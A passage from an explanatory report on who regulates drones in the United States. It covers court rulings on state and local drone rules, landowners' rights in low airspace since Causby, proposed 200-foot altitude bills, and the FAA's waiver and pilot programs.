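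The trial judge ruled for the coalition. The county's general power to manage parks did not "expressly" authorize drone rules, so its rules conflicted with the state law. The judge also rejected the county's claim to control the low-altitude airspace above its own land. The Texas law restricts drones at sites such as jails, and the FAA might accept a low-altitude limit there, but Ottawa County's restriction failed because the Michigan legislature had withheld the power to impose it.

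On appeal, the county stopped defending its rules under the state drone law and argued instead that, like any landowner, it could use trespass law to keep drones off its property. In *Michigan Coalition of Drone Operators v Ottawa County* (2022), the Michigan Court of Appeals affirmed the trial judge's order but refused to consider the new argument because nobody had raised it in the trial court. As a result, the appeals court never tested the judge's interpretation of the drone law, and a Michigan county could still try the trespass argument in a future case.

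Greenblatt told Magill that several other local governments in Michigan, including Mackinac Island, still had bans. Bridge Michigan reported that the coalition had to sue one government at a time, so it wanted a ruling that would cover them all. In June 2024 the coalition sued the University of Michigan, which prohibits flights over its property without a waiver. Greenblatt said that violators faced at least 10 days in jail. The university argued that the state law did not apply to it because it was not a political subdivision of the state. Greenblatt also told Michigan Public (2024) that only the U.S. government may regulate the navigable airspace over the campus. The Michigan Court of Claims heard the case in December 2024.

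Michigan's experience suggests that a clear state law makes these cases easier to win, but someone still has to find each unlawful ordinance and pay a lawyer to challenge it.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

More recent cases have concerned free speech and federal decisions more than local bans. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld Michigan's ban on using drones to find deer that hunters have shot. Drone Deer Recovery, an Ohio company, wanted to locate the deer with thermal cameras and tell hunters where they were, and argued that sharing the location was protected speech. According to DroneXL's *Shocking Ruling Crushes Drone Deer Recovery in Michigan* (2025), the judges accepted that the company's work had free-speech implications but upheld the ban. On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Dorsey's *High Court Leaves Intact Mich. Drone Hunting Restrictions*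 (2026). Together with the Texas decision, the Michigan ruling suggests that states have considerable room to restrict drone use, even when it involves gathering information.

The FAA's own flight restrictions have also been challenged on free-speech grounds. In September 2026, civil liberties and photographers' groups, including the press photographers who had sued Texas, asked a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to strike down a restriction that, they said, made it a crime to record immigration agents with a drone. *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction* (Cope, 2026) sets out their position that the First Amendment protects the recording of law enforcement. The FAA's lawyers could use Willett's argument that a flight restriction is not a speech restriction, but the Washington court does not have to follow the Fifth Circuit. Willett also stressed that the Texas surveillance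 law protects private people and leaves photographers free to film public property, which could help the photographers in this case.

A week later, fifteen states, including New York and California, and Harris County, Texas, sued the FAA over its environmental review of planned rules for drone deliveries. They said the agency had not properly examined the safety risks and environmental effects of more deliveries, according to *US states challenge FAA environmental review of commercial drone package rules* (Shepardson, 2026). A state can argue that the FAA skipped a step required by federal law even if the state has no power to regulate drone flight paths. Such a challenge could affect deliveries across the country, while a local ordinance affects only one city.

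### How far do the rulings reach?

A trial court's decision settles the dispute between the parties, but other judges don't have to follow it. The FAA or a city attorney may cite *Singer* as a warning, but a different federal judge in Massachusetts could disagree with it. An appeals court's decision binds lower courts, but only within its own territory.

| Ruling | Main question | Who must follow it |
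|---|---|---|
| *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017) | Does federal law preempt Newton's rules? | The parties |
| *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024) | Does Texas's drone law violate the First Amendment, or does federal law preempt it? | Federal courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas |
| Genesee County injunction (2020) | May the county enforce its drone ordinance? | The parties |
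| Ottawa County appeal (2022) | Should the order against the county's rules stand? | The parties, since the opinion is unpublished |

Other judges can still find a trial court's reasoning persuasive, sometimes to reach the opposite result. Drone operators had won *Singer*, but Pitman quoted it when he dismissed the preemption claim against Texas's drone law, because Young had also written that the FAA expected some state and local rules.

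The Texas decision is also narrow. The journalists had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a whole law instead of one use of it. Willett called this the hardest kind of challenge to win and left room for later challenges to particular prosecutions. If Texas charged a photographer for filming flooded houses from the air after a hurricane, the photographer could still argue that the prosecution violated the First Amendment.

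The rulings suggest that a city or state drone law is more likely to survive in court if it lists a few sites, with a reason for each, than if it imposes a general requirement to ask permission. A city would also need to check whether its state allows it to make drone rules. The rulings give much less guidance on the air over an ordinary house. Young did not need to decide how low navigable airspace extends, because Newton's rule for city property had no upper limit, and the Michigan appeals court declined to consider what a landowner may do about drones overhead.

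## Who controls the air just above private land?

No federal statute sets the height at which a landowner's control of the air ends. The Supreme Court held in 1946 that landowners have rights in the air just above their land, but it named no height. Since 2017, members of Congress have proposed giving states and landowners more power over drones below 200 feet, but Congress has not enacted any of these proposals. A person who objects to a drone over their yard must therefore rely mainly on state law, much of which courts developed for airplanes.

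### A chicken farm in North Carolina

In 1942 the U.S. military began flying bombers and fighters from an airport near Greensboro, North Carolina. The approach to one runway crossed the Causby family's chicken farm at 83 feet, 18 feet above the tallest tree. The noise and landing lights kept the family awake. Frightened chickens flew into the walls and died, as many as ten in a day and about 150 in all. The Causbys gave up the chicken business and sued the government for taking their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

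In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the government argued that its planes had followed an approved path through navigable airspace, and that landowners do not own air they have not built in. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It agreed that land ownership no longer extends upward without limit, since every transcontinental flight would then expose the operator to countless trespass suits. But it held that a landowner must have "exclusive control of the immediate reaches" of the air, because otherwise nobody could put up a building or plant a tree. Flights over private land take property if they are low and frequent enough to interfere directly and immediately with the use of the land.

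The justices did not need to say how high the immediate reaches extend. The trial court had already found that the flights reduced the farm's value, and 83 feet was well below the minimum safe altitudes of the time (300 to 1,000 feet). The justices sent the case back for a more exact description of what the government had taken.

The lower court then named a height, but only for this farm. In *Causby v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Court of Claims found that the government had taken the right to fly between 83 and 365 feet. The judges reached the upper figure by adding the height of the tallest tree, 65 feet, to the lowest minimum safe altitude, 300 feet. Flights above that did not interfere with any likely use of the farm. The judges said land where someone might realistically put up a taller building would present "a different problem". The Causbys won $1,435 plus interest.

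*Causby* left open whether a regulation setting the minimum safe altitude at 83 feet would have been valid. The Transportation Department's view that navigable airspace for drones starts at ground level raises much the same issue. *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962) suggests that calling the air navigable does not defeat a landowner's claim. Congress had by then added takeoff and landing paths to the definition of navigable airspace, and the Court still required compensation for low flights.

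*Causby* also left open whether a state may write flight rules, since it decided only when the government must pay a landowner. Property rights in low air do not by themselves give a state authority over flights there. A farmer may own a crop-dusting plane, for example, but the FAA still regulates how it flies.

### What GAO found unresolved

GAO's 2020 legal study listed the main open questions. GAO's lawyers interviewed 66 experts, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild, which had a lawyer among the experts.

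It is unclear whether Congress's power over interstate commerce reaches every low flight. It easily covers a company that delivers packages for pay, but a child flying a toy drone 20 feet above the family's own lawn is a harder case. In *Huerta v. Haughwout* (2016), a federal judge in Connecticut doubted that Congress could regulate everything airborne over a person's own property, including objects that pose no plausible threat to air transport or interstate commerce. The remark was not part of the ruling, so it is not binding.

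If Congress has this power, it is unclear whether Congress has given all of it to the FAA, and whether it meant to displace state rules at low altitude. Landowners might seek compensation, according to GAO, if the FAA expressly authorized drone flights in the immediate reaches of their land, or if federal law overrode a state trespass rule that protected that air. The Postal Service might also owe them money if its mail delivery drones substantially interfered with their use of the land. GAO found no court ruling on such claims.

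FAA practice gives landowners some support. The agency requires airports that accept certain federal grants to acquire the property rights they need, including rights to fly over neighboring land. GAO took this as a sign that the FAA recognizes property rights in low-altitude airspace, at least for manned aircraft. Transportation Department officials declined to say whether GAO was right.

A Kentucky case could have settled the question. In 2015 William Merideth shot down a neighbor's drone over his property and later cited *Causby* in his defense. A state judge dismissed the criminal charges, saying the drone had invaded Merideth's privacy. The drone's owner then sued in federal court, but the judge there found that the dispute depended on state law and that he had no authority to decide it.

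### Three bills with a 200-foot line

The Drone Federalism Act of 2017 would have required the FAA to allow state, local and tribal rules on the time, manner and place of flights below 200 feet or within 200 feet of a structure. It would also have required a landowner's permission for some low flights. In The Daily Signal's *Let the States Lead on Drone Regulation*, two of the bill's Senate sponsors argued that the FAA would remain responsible for the overall safety of the skies. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Drone Federalism Act of 2017* (2017), shows the bill went no further than the Senate Commerce Committee.

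The U.S. House of Representatives' *Drone Innovation Act of 2017* (2017) used the same height but gave landowners less control. It defined flights up to 200 feet as "local" and directed the Transportation Department to write guidelines for state and local rules on them. Landowners could not sue over a drone crossing alone unless the drone substantially interfered with the use of the land or crossed repeatedly. The FAA could authorize low flights without the owner's permission except where people had a reasonable expectation of privacy. States could not stop drones from reaching the navigable airspace.

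U.S. Senator Mike Lee's *Drone Integration and Zoning Act* (2025) goes furthest. It defines the immediate reaches as the air within 200 feet of the ground and would remove them from the navigable airspace for drones. The FAA could not authorize a flight there without the property owner's permission. States and cities could set reasonable limits on speed, hours and places, even to protect public safety, a subject the FAA now treats as its own. The FAA would have exclusive authority over drones between 200 and 400 feet. The bill would also end the protection that the Airline Deregulation Act gives drone delivery companies against some state laws. Earlier Senate versions date from 2019 and 2021.

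### The case for a line

Snead and Seibler (2017) wrote *Cooperative Federalism and Low-Altitude Drone Operations* for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization. They argued from *Causby* that if some low air is private property, states should help govern it, because property is mostly a matter of state law. That is a good argument for letting states define trespass but a weaker one for a single height, since the judges in *Causby* chose 365 feet for one farm and based the figure on how people were likely to use that farm.

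Snead and Seibler next argued that most harm from small drones is local. A beginner might damage a neighbor's roof, or noise from a delivery hub might annoy people who live nearby. City officials know when a parade will fill Main Street, while the FAA usually does not. On enforcement, they noted that the FAA had about 50,000 employees for all its work, while state and local police forces had about 750,000 sworn officers. That is a reason for local police to help enforce drone rules, but not for every city to write its own.

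Snead and Seibler compared drones to cars. Federal regulators set safety standards for vehicles, states license drivers, and cities set speed limits. They expected most drones to fly only a few miles, within one or a handful of jurisdictions, and thought mapping software could tell operators the local rules. Trucking companies already cope with traffic laws that vary from place to place.

The comparison is reasonable for a real estate photographer who never leaves one lot. It is less convincing for deliveries in a metropolitan area, where a drone can cross several towns in a few miles. If all of those towns ban evening flights, software can show an operator the bans, but it cannot find a legal evening route through the towns.

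In *Drone Technology, Airspace Design, and Aerial Law in States and Cities*, a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Skorup (2020) proposed that if Congress and the FAA did not act, courts should presume that regular drone flights below 200 feet are trespass. He argued that few manned aircraft fly below that height and that most small drones are fairly quiet when flying above it. The FAA also generally requires no notice of new structures shorter than 200 feet, and he took this as a sign that the agency sees little danger to air traffic there.

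Skorup's evidence on noise could support a line below 200 feet. Drones from Wing, Google's sister company, were cruising between 100 and 200 feet in Virginia, and local mayors reported no major noise complaints. Other scholars have proposed lines at 350 and 500 feet. The 200-foot line is a compromise between competing uses of the air, and *Causby* does not require it.

### The case against

Every drone flight begins and ends near the ground, so opponents of an altitude line argue that giving cities and landowners control of the lowest 200 feet would let them decide whether a drone reaches the air that the FAA controls. They would also control half of the 400 feet that most small drones may use. Transportation Department officials told GAO that differing state and local restrictions already threatened investment and innovation. According to FLYING's *Drone Federalism Act Would Shift Regulation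 to State and Local Governments*, critics of the 2017 Senate bill feared that fragmented rules would hurt drone racing leagues as well as businesses.

Safety is another objection. A police helicopter may have to fly low over a town, and its crew needs drone pilots to follow predictable rules. The bills address this only in part. Lee's bill bars local restrictions that create a significant safety hazard in the navigable airspace, but someone would have to show that a particular speed limit or flight ban created such a hazard.

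Industry groups also read *Causby* narrowly. Some told GAO that it protects property in land, not in air, and that its remarks about owning the air may not bind later courts. The opinion gives this reading some support, because the U.S. Supreme Court measured the harm by its effect on the land below. But the Court also said that landowners own the air they can use along with their land, even if they have not built in it, and that statement is hard to read as being only about land.

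The groups' preemption argument works against a height line set by a state but not one set by Congress, which gives the FAA its authority. When legal drafters proposed that states treat flights below a set height as trespass, drone companies replied that only the FAA may close airspace. Congress could change that by passing one of these bills.

### A delivery to a porch

Suppose a delivery drone cruises at 250 feet over a suburb and then descends to a customer's porch. Under Lee's bill, the FAA alone would regulate the cruise. Once the drone descended to 200 feet, city rules would apply and it would need the property owner's permission. The customer ordered the package, so permission should be easy to get, unless she rents and her landlord objects.

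The permission a drone needs also depends on how it descends. If it comes straight down over the customer's lot, it needs permission for that lot only, but if it descends gradually, it crosses the neighbors' yards below 200 feet, and each neighbor could refuse. Under the Drone Innovation Act, a neighbor could not sue over one harmless crossing but might be able to sue if the drone came every day.

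The city's powers are harder to work out. Lee's bill would let it ban deliveries late at night. It also says that cities may not unreasonably impede a commercial drone's climb to the navigable airspace or its descent from it, but a later clause says that nothing in this prohibition stops them from regulating drones below 200 feet. The whole trip between the porch and the navigable airspace takes place below 200 feet, so if the city banned all flights there, the company would cite the prohibition and the city would cite the exception. A judge would probably try to preserve both by allowing ordinary limits but not a complete ban. The court would then have to decide how much restriction to allow, much as courts must under the FAA's division of authority by subject.

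A height line could also give companies a strong reason to fly higher, because a drone that cruised at 150 feet, as some of Wing's did, would need permission from every owner on its route. Higher flights would help the people living under the route but would do little for the customer's next-door neighbor, because the drone would still have to come down to make the delivery.

### Trespass without a fixed height

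State trespass law can protect landowners without dividing the airspace, but it contains two competing rules. Under the traditional rule, a person trespasses by causing an object to enter the air above someone else's land, even if it does no harm. A tree branch or a telephone wire can count. Courts and legislatures developed a more lenient rule for aircraft, under which a flight is generally a trespass only if it enters the immediate reaches of the airspace above the land and substantially interferes with the owner's use and enjoyment of the land.

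Drone companies prefer the aircraft rule because federal law defines drones as aircraft. Some property lawyers respond that a small machine hovering near a window is more like a wire than an airliner. The choice of rule could decide a case about the porch delivery, since a single pass over the neighbor's yard at 100 feet might be trespass under the traditional rule but would probably be lawful under the aircraft rule. If the drone hovered there for ten minutes every evening, the neighbor would have a stronger claim under either rule.

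The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states, tried to settle the matter. Its committee began work in late 2017 and produced nine drafts. Some drafts made any flight below a set height, either 100 or 200 feet, a trespass without proof of harm. After industry groups objected, the committee turned to a 12-factor test of substantial interference. Three national bar organizations specializing in property and real estate law opposed that version, partly because judges could "balance away" landowners' rights. The commission withdrew the draft before a vote in July 2019 and suspended the work in January 2020.

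States have set different rules. Skorup lists a Nevada law that bars flights below 250 feet over private property once the owner has notified the operator, and a Louisiana law that makes it criminal trespass to fly a drone over someone's property without permission. The FAA accepts state laws based on substantial interference but has not accepted a general height cutoff.

An interference test suits the reasoning in *Causby* better than a fixed height does, because the same flight can ruin a chicken farm but disturb nobody at a warehouse. Under that test, though, a company may not learn whether its route was legal until after a lawsuit. A fixed height gives clearer notice but would treat the farm and the warehouse alike.

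### Flight limits on request

Congress took a narrower approach in section 2209 of the FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016, which required the FAA to create a process for operators or owners of certain fixed sites to request limits on drone flights nearby. The original list of sites included energy facilities, oil refineries, chemical plants and amusement parks. Congress added railroad facilities in 2018. In 2024 it added state prisons and removed a category for other locations that warranted limits.

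The FAA was supposed to have the process ready by January 2017, but DroneXL's *FAA Section 2209 NPRM Drops* (2026) reported that the agency missed the deadline by nine years. The FAA published its proposal, *Designation—Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft* (2026), in May 2026. The FAA (2026) later extended the original July 6 comment deadline, and the rule remains a proposal.

Under the proposal, a site must qualify as critical infrastructure, and its operator must show that a restriction is necessary for aviation safety, national security, homeland security or the protection of people and property on the ground. The operator would have to describe drone activity over the site, the damage a drone could do and how the restriction would fit into its security plans. The FAA would also consider whether the operator had tried other reasonable measures. It would then publish the request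 for at least 30 days of public comment before making a final decision.

Under an ordinary restriction, operators flying under Part 107, the planned Part 108 and several other sets of FAA rules could still cross the site if they notified it, took the shortest practicable time and broadcast Remote ID, a signal that gives the drone's identity and location. A stricter kind of restriction, for sensitive federal sites and some others facing credible threats, would require operators to get permission from both the responsible government agency and the FAA. The FAA estimated a total cost of $21 million to $31 million a year, assuming that more than 9,000 sites obtained restrictions.

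This process might help a refinery but not a homeowner, because a house is not critical infrastructure and privacy is not one of the permitted reasons. The proposal also would not give states any power to close airspace, and it restates the FAA's position on preemption.

The FAA's proposed rule under section 2209 could weaken some state laws. In a 2020 letter about that section, drone groups asked the FAA to preempt state no-fly zones. If the FAA finishes the rule, operators may argue that a state cannot close the air over a refinery after the agency has refused to, or ban flights the agency would allow. A state could reply that its law serves another purpose, such as privacy, and cite the Fifth Circuit's decision upholding the Texas restrictions.

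### Why has Congress not drawn a line?

The main obstacle appears to be disagreement about property more than a lack of proposals. Landowners' groups want the right to exclude drones, while companies need to fly through the same air to make deliveries. The Uniform Law Commission's drafts failed over similar differences, even though its members did not have to settle the federal government's role. A line at 100 feet would leave landowners with little protection, and one at 500 feet would put almost all small drone flights under local control.

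Congress also postponed the choice in 2018 by asking GAO to study the division of authority. The Transportation Department was already testing state and local participation in a pilot program. Neither the study nor the pilot produced a federal height line. Lee's 2025 bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

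## What did test programs and waivers achieve?

Waivers and test programs let companies and governments fly drones in ways the general rules did not allow, and gave the FAA experience to use in writing new rules. They did much less to settle who should regulate the flights. One federal program, which was supposed to find ways to balance local and national interests, logged more than 21,000 flights, but its final report describes no local limit on when, where or how drones could fly. Part 108, the general rule that would make many waivers unnecessary, missed its deadline in December 2026.

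### Permission before general rules

The FAA had until August 2014 to finish its first rules for small drones, but it did not issue Part 107 until June 2016. In the meantime, companies relied on section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, which let the Secretary of Transportation decide that certain drones could fly safely before general rules existed, even without an airworthiness certificate. The FAA granted the first section 333 exemption in 2014. Snead (2017) explained in *The FAA Is Empowering States to Regulate Drones* that each company needed its own exemption to fly commercially. A roofing company that wanted to photograph a roof had to apply even if its competitors already had permission for the same kind of flight.

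Under Part 107, a company no longer had to ask permission for ordinary flights, as long as it followed the rules. It needed a waiver only for something more unusual, such as having one pilot fly several drones at once. Even with a waiver, it had to obey state privacy and trespass law.

Part 107 does not cover air carriers, so a delivery company needed an air carrier certificate to carry other people's goods for pay beyond visual line of sight. It had to fly under Part 135, which was written for manned aircraft, and then ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for a drone, such as carrying the flight manual on board.

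| Route to permission | Began | Flights it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Section 333 exemption | 2014 | Commercial flights before Part 107 |
| Part 107 waiver | 2016 | Flights outside the limits of Part 107 |
| Air carrier certificate, with exemptions | 2019 | Paid delivery of other people's goods beyond visual line of sight |
| Part 108 | Not yet final | Routine flights beyond visual line of sight |

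### What applicants had to prove

An applicant for a Part 107 waiver has to submit two documents, according to GAO's *FAA Should Improve Its Approach to Integrating Drones* (2023). One describes the flight, its location, its limits and the crew's procedures. The other has to show that the operation would be safe by analyzing what could go wrong and how the operator would reduce each risk. For example, a utility that wanted to inspect a power line out of the pilot's sight would have to explain how its drone would avoid a low-flying crop duster.

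In its guidance, the FAA asked applicants for detailed procedures to avoid collisions with other aircraft but gave no examples of procedures it would approve. Applicants had to propose something and wait for the FAA's opinion. One company told GAO that this trial and error made it hard to justify spending more money on drones.

FAA officials replied that they were still working out how to judge new kinds of flights, and that the industry had not yet agreed on standards for the technology that detects and avoids other aircraft. They also said that waivers are exceptions, which limits how far the agency can standardize them, and that applicants are responsible for proving safety. That position is reasonable for a new kind of flight but becomes weaker after many similar flights. In 2022 an FAA advisory committee recommended ready-made risk assessments for common types of flight. Officials agreed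 that something like this could speed up reviews, but GAO found that they had no plans to produce it.

The FAA denied most of the requests it received for Part 107 waivers in fiscal years 2019 through 2021. Of 17,098 requests, it denied 10,712 (about 63 percent), approved 3,492 (about 20 percent), and partially approved 97. The remaining 2,797 were withdrawn or canceled. FAA officials said that most of the denials were for incomplete applications, so the figures don't show that most of the proposed flights were dangerous.

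Even a good waiver application could take a long time to process. At a congressional hearing in November 2017, a representative of Southern Company, an electric utility, said he had been waiting more than a year for a waiver to inspect transmission lines. The National Academy of Public Administration's *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, found that the FAA could take up to 90 days to process a waiver once the applicant had completed the paperwork. Several people told the reviewers that the paperwork was difficult to complete without previous experience.

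Part of the trouble came from within the FAA, where several offices might review the same request. Ten of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed said different offices had given them conflicting information. One company had a waiver to fly a large drone beyond visual line of sight, but the FAA later told it to stop using that drone and apply again through another process. A day later, officials advised the company not to apply because a different office would reject the request. The drone had been grounded for several months when GAO spoke to the company.

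The FAA was also supposed to learn from waivers which rules it could safely relax. Night flying is the best example. In late 2017 an FAA official called it "almost commonplace" under waivers, and in 2021 the agency allowed it without one. Officials told GAO that they had also used lessons from approved waivers in the 2021 rule on flights over people, but they could not document which ones. The FAA had collected thousands of detailed safety plans, but its waiver database had no searchable field for identifying the more complex flights, and the agency had no formal process for drawing lessons from applications.

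### Nine governments and 21,000 flights

President Trump ordered the Integration Pilot Program in October 2017. It paired state, local and tribal governments with companies to test drone operations under FAA supervision. The Transportation Department chose ten governments in May 2018, but a mosquito control district in Florida later withdrew because it lacked the money. The nine that stayed were:

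- the transportation departments of Kansas, North Carolina and North Dakota
- the cities of Reno and San Diego
- the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma
- the University of Alaska Fairbanks
- the airport authority for Memphis and Shelby County
- a Virginia state authority that promotes innovation

Their teams worked in 36 operating environments, including a remote pipeline and a hospital campus. In its final report, the FAA counted more than 21,000 flights by October 25, 2020, when the program ended. No flight injured anyone or damaged property. Package delivery made up 15,129 of the flights, though that includes training flights and return trips without a package.

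Some of these projects became useful services. In Raleigh, North Carolina, UPS drones carried medical specimens from a surgery center across a city street to a hospital laboratory. The team made 1,663 flights and cut the average delivery time from an hour to three minutes. In Chula Vista, near San Diego, police sent drones to emergency calls on 3,900 flights. Drones that arrived first took 110 seconds on average, while officers responding to the most urgent calls without a drone took about six minutes. The police also found they did not need to send a patrol car in 986 cases. These numbers come from the participants and are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest real time savings.

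The program also produced the first two air carrier certificates for drone companies, both in 2019. One went to Wing for its deliveries in Christiansburg, Virginia, and the other to UPS Flight Forward, the company behind the Raleigh flights. Progress after that was slow. By September 2022 the FAA had received 48 requests and issued four certificates. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) puts the total at seven.

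These certificates also affect the dispute over local rules, because the Airline Deregulation Act may protect certified delivery companies. A program meant to bring local governments into drone policy therefore helped create the kind of company they find hardest to regulate.

The teams made less progress on flights beyond visual line of sight. Only 5 percent of the program's flights supported such advanced operations. Ground radar and onboard sensors could help a drone avoid other aircraft, but they cost too much for widespread use, and no team had found a complete solution by the end of the program. In Alaska, the first flights covered five miles of the roughly 800-mile trans-Alaska pipeline.

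The FAA concluded that waivers had worked well for trying out new operations but would not be enough for a large industry. Approving flights case by case was "cumbersome" for both sides and limited the number of flights. Approving flights beyond visual line of sight through Part 107 "might not be scalable" as demand grew. The agency recommended moving to certification and revised regulations.

Later figures support that conclusion, but also show that case-by-case approvals could grow substantially. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, approvals for operations beyond visual line of sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The forecast for 2027 was more than a million, at least 37 times the 2023 figure.

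### Did any city try its own limits?

As well as drone flights, the president's order called for the program to test "various models of State, local, and tribal government involvement" in writing and enforcing federal drone rules. One of the program's official objectives was to identify "the most effective models of balancing local and national interests".

At the November 2017 hearing, the FAA's deputy administrator, Daniel Elwell, said the agency would work with communities on limits to the time, place and manner of low flights. According to Snead, Elwell indicated that these limits would be "enacted by the local government by legislation or regulation" and enforced locally, while the FAA continued to enforce federal law. A town could, for example, have banned deliveries after 9 p.m. or kept drones away from a playground during recess.

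Snead welcomed the plan as a step toward shared regulation, the idea behind the Drone Federalism Act of 2017. The drone industry was less keen. A month earlier, the president of its main trade association had said that the rules had to be the same in Topeka, Kansas, as in Washington, D.C.

An appendix to the FAA's final report matches the program's achievements to its objectives. It lists two achievements for the objective of finding the best models for balancing local and national interests. The first was having "facilitated collaboration" among federal, state, local and tribal governments. The second was a tabletop exercise, a discussion of imagined situations, held with North Carolina in January 2020. Participants discussed what part states and cities might play in managing low-altitude drone traffic, and what might discourage them from running such a system themselves.

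Neither achievement is a model that another state could copy. The final report, including its appendix, describes no local curfew, no-fly zone or other limit on time, place or manner. Some teams adjusted their plans after hearing from residents. San Diego asked people which uses they would welcome most and chose its flights accordingly, and feedback in Christiansburg influenced what the drones delivered. But the people running the projects made these choices. A resident who disliked the flights could complain but had no new local rule to rely on.

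Even the tabletop exercise led to little local power, since the FAA's 2023 fact sheet treats local traffic control systems for drones as preempted.

The objective about who should make the rules seems to have faded when the FAA decided how to measure success. The agency combined eight official objectives into three broader ones: safe integration, effects on communities, and information for FAA policy. Under the second, participants studied public support for drones and looked for ways to answer local concerns.

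The teams reported 12,883 public comments, of which 30 percent expressed general support and 11 percent general opposition. Safety and privacy concerns each accounted for 7 percent, and noise or visual disturbance for 1 percent. The comments are weak evidence of what the wider public thought, since each team collected them in its own way and many came from events where the team was promoting its project. The FAA said it would consider running its own surveys to get consistent results. The comments also can't show whether people would have wanted their city to set limits, or how those limits would have affected the flights.

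The choice of participants probably made the program less likely to test local limits. Governments joined because they wanted drone flights, and they needed a company willing to fly and the FAA's approval. A city like Newton, which had tried to restrict drones, had little reason to apply, and a participating city that imposed a curfew would have been restricting its own partner. The program could show how a willing government and a company work together, but not what happens when a city wants fewer flights than a company does.

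In a simple trial, two similar towns with drone delivery services could have adopted different evening delivery hours for six months while the FAA compared complaints, detours and canceled flights. The results could have helped the FAA explain how much impairment of the airspace is too much, which its fact sheet leaves open.

The program had modest success with its flights but achieved almost nothing toward its aim of finding a workable division of authority.

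### Lessons that arrived late

The Transportation Department's inspector general audited the program in 2022. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the audit found that the FAA had made progress but that the results had not fully met the expectations of the industry and the participants. Staff turnover and poor coordination between FAA offices had frustrated participants, and problems with planning and data had held the program back. The FAA replied that the program was exploratory and that the agency was still learning how to integrate drones safely.

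The findings also came out too late for some of the people who needed them. The FAA published its final report in December 2021, more than a year after the last flight. In the meantime, it had set up an advisory committee to recommend rules for flights beyond visual line of sight, the program's main unsolved problem. The committee said it could not consider the program's lessons because it never received the report. FAA officials told GAO that the report took a long time to review because the review involved people outside the agency. They could not give an example of a completed drone regulation that had used the program's lessons.

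### BEYOND and the test sites

The FAA started a successor program, called BEYOND, the day after the Integration Pilot Program ended. Eight of the nine governments continued, while San Diego dropped out as a lead participant, partly because of limited resources. The FAA gave the teams no money, so the governments and their partners contributed their own staff and equipment.

BEYOND focused on a technical problem the first program had left unsolved, which was flying beyond visual line of sight without human observers along the route. Its teams were to make such flights, then show that they could do so repeatedly and on a larger scale. The FAA also asked them to measure the benefits of drones and address community concerns. Balancing local and national interests was no longer among the main objectives the FAA described to GAO.

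Judged by its own goals, BEYOND did better than its predecessor. It had recorded 70,563 flights by the end of its first phase in 2024, and 48,383 of them (about 69 percent) were beyond visual line of sight, according to Unmanned Airspace. But the inspector general found that a lack of variety among its participants and missions had limited its effectiveness. The same eight governments had been working with the FAA for about six years, and the agency may not learn much from their experience about places with different terrain, denser airspace or less enthusiastic officials.

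The FAA announced a second phase on August 27, 2026, open to up to eight new participants (AirPro News, *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration*, 2026). It will cover drone operations at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, 2026). New participants could add the variety that the inspector general found missing, but these topics mostly concern how drones fit in with other air traffic, not what a city may restrict.

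The FAA also relies on seven test sites, where companies can try out drones in airspace set aside for testing. Six date from a competition under the 2012 act, and Congress added a seventh in 2016. Public bodies such as universities and state agencies run the sites, which cover different climates and landscapes. The Alaska site, for instance, focuses more on long-distance deliveries because many communities there depend on aviation.

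The FAA does not pay the test sites' running costs, so they depend on customer fees. Customers often need an FAA authorization before they can fly, which can take 30 to 90 days, and the site loses income when the FAA delays or refuses it. NASA and the Defense Department have their own test locations where companies don't need an FAA authorization, and some companies test abroad because it is cheaper and quicker.

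This arrangement also limits what the FAA learns. According to the National Academy of Public Administration, the company that pays for a test owns the results, and the site often has to keep them confidential. The FAA receives reports on the flights but can't direct a site to answer a particular research question without paying for the work. The site managers said they wanted a clearer idea of what data the FAA needed.

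The Academy's reviewers found that research by the FAA's partners generally met the agency's requests and informed its rules. Their main criticism was the time it took, generally two to three years from a research question to a completed study. Some companies in BEYOND went out of business before they could finish testing their products. The reviewers recommended training for applicants and standard timelines for waiver decisions. They also urged the FAA to analyze waiver applications systematically, since these show what companies are developing, and to ask Congress for basic funding for BEYOND and the test sites.

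The money matters for local governments as well as for research. A program that pays nothing will tend to attract governments that already have staff and a drone company ready to help. A small town worried about noise has neither. Federal funding could help such a town take part, although the FAA would still have to let it test a limit.

### Part 108 misses its deadline

The FAA and its critics agreed that flights beyond visual line of sight needed general rules. The advisory committee delivered its recommendations in March 2022, and officials then expected to publish a proposal in early 2024. The proposed rule, Part 108, came out on August 7, 2025, well after Congress's deadline.

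The most disputed part of the proposal is which aircraft must give way. Drones must currently yield to manned aircraft. Under the proposal, a manned aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to yield to a drone. Ryan listed several exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport and flights over the most densely populated areas.

The change would help drone companies, because their drones would not need expensive radar or cameras to detect aircraft that broadcast their position. It would be harder on pilots of old planes with no transmitter, who may not see a small drone in time to avoid it. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants to keep right-of-way rules based on how easily each aircraft can maneuver. It also wants drones to be able to detect every aircraft, including those that don't broadcast.

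In January 2026 the FAA reopened the public comment period on these provisions until February 11. Around the same time, GAO found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and manned aircraft. Ryan's *GAO Flags Gaps in Drone Airspace Safety* reports that GAO recommended concrete steps with measurable milestones and a clear definition of federal and nonfederal roles. The Transportation Department agreed.

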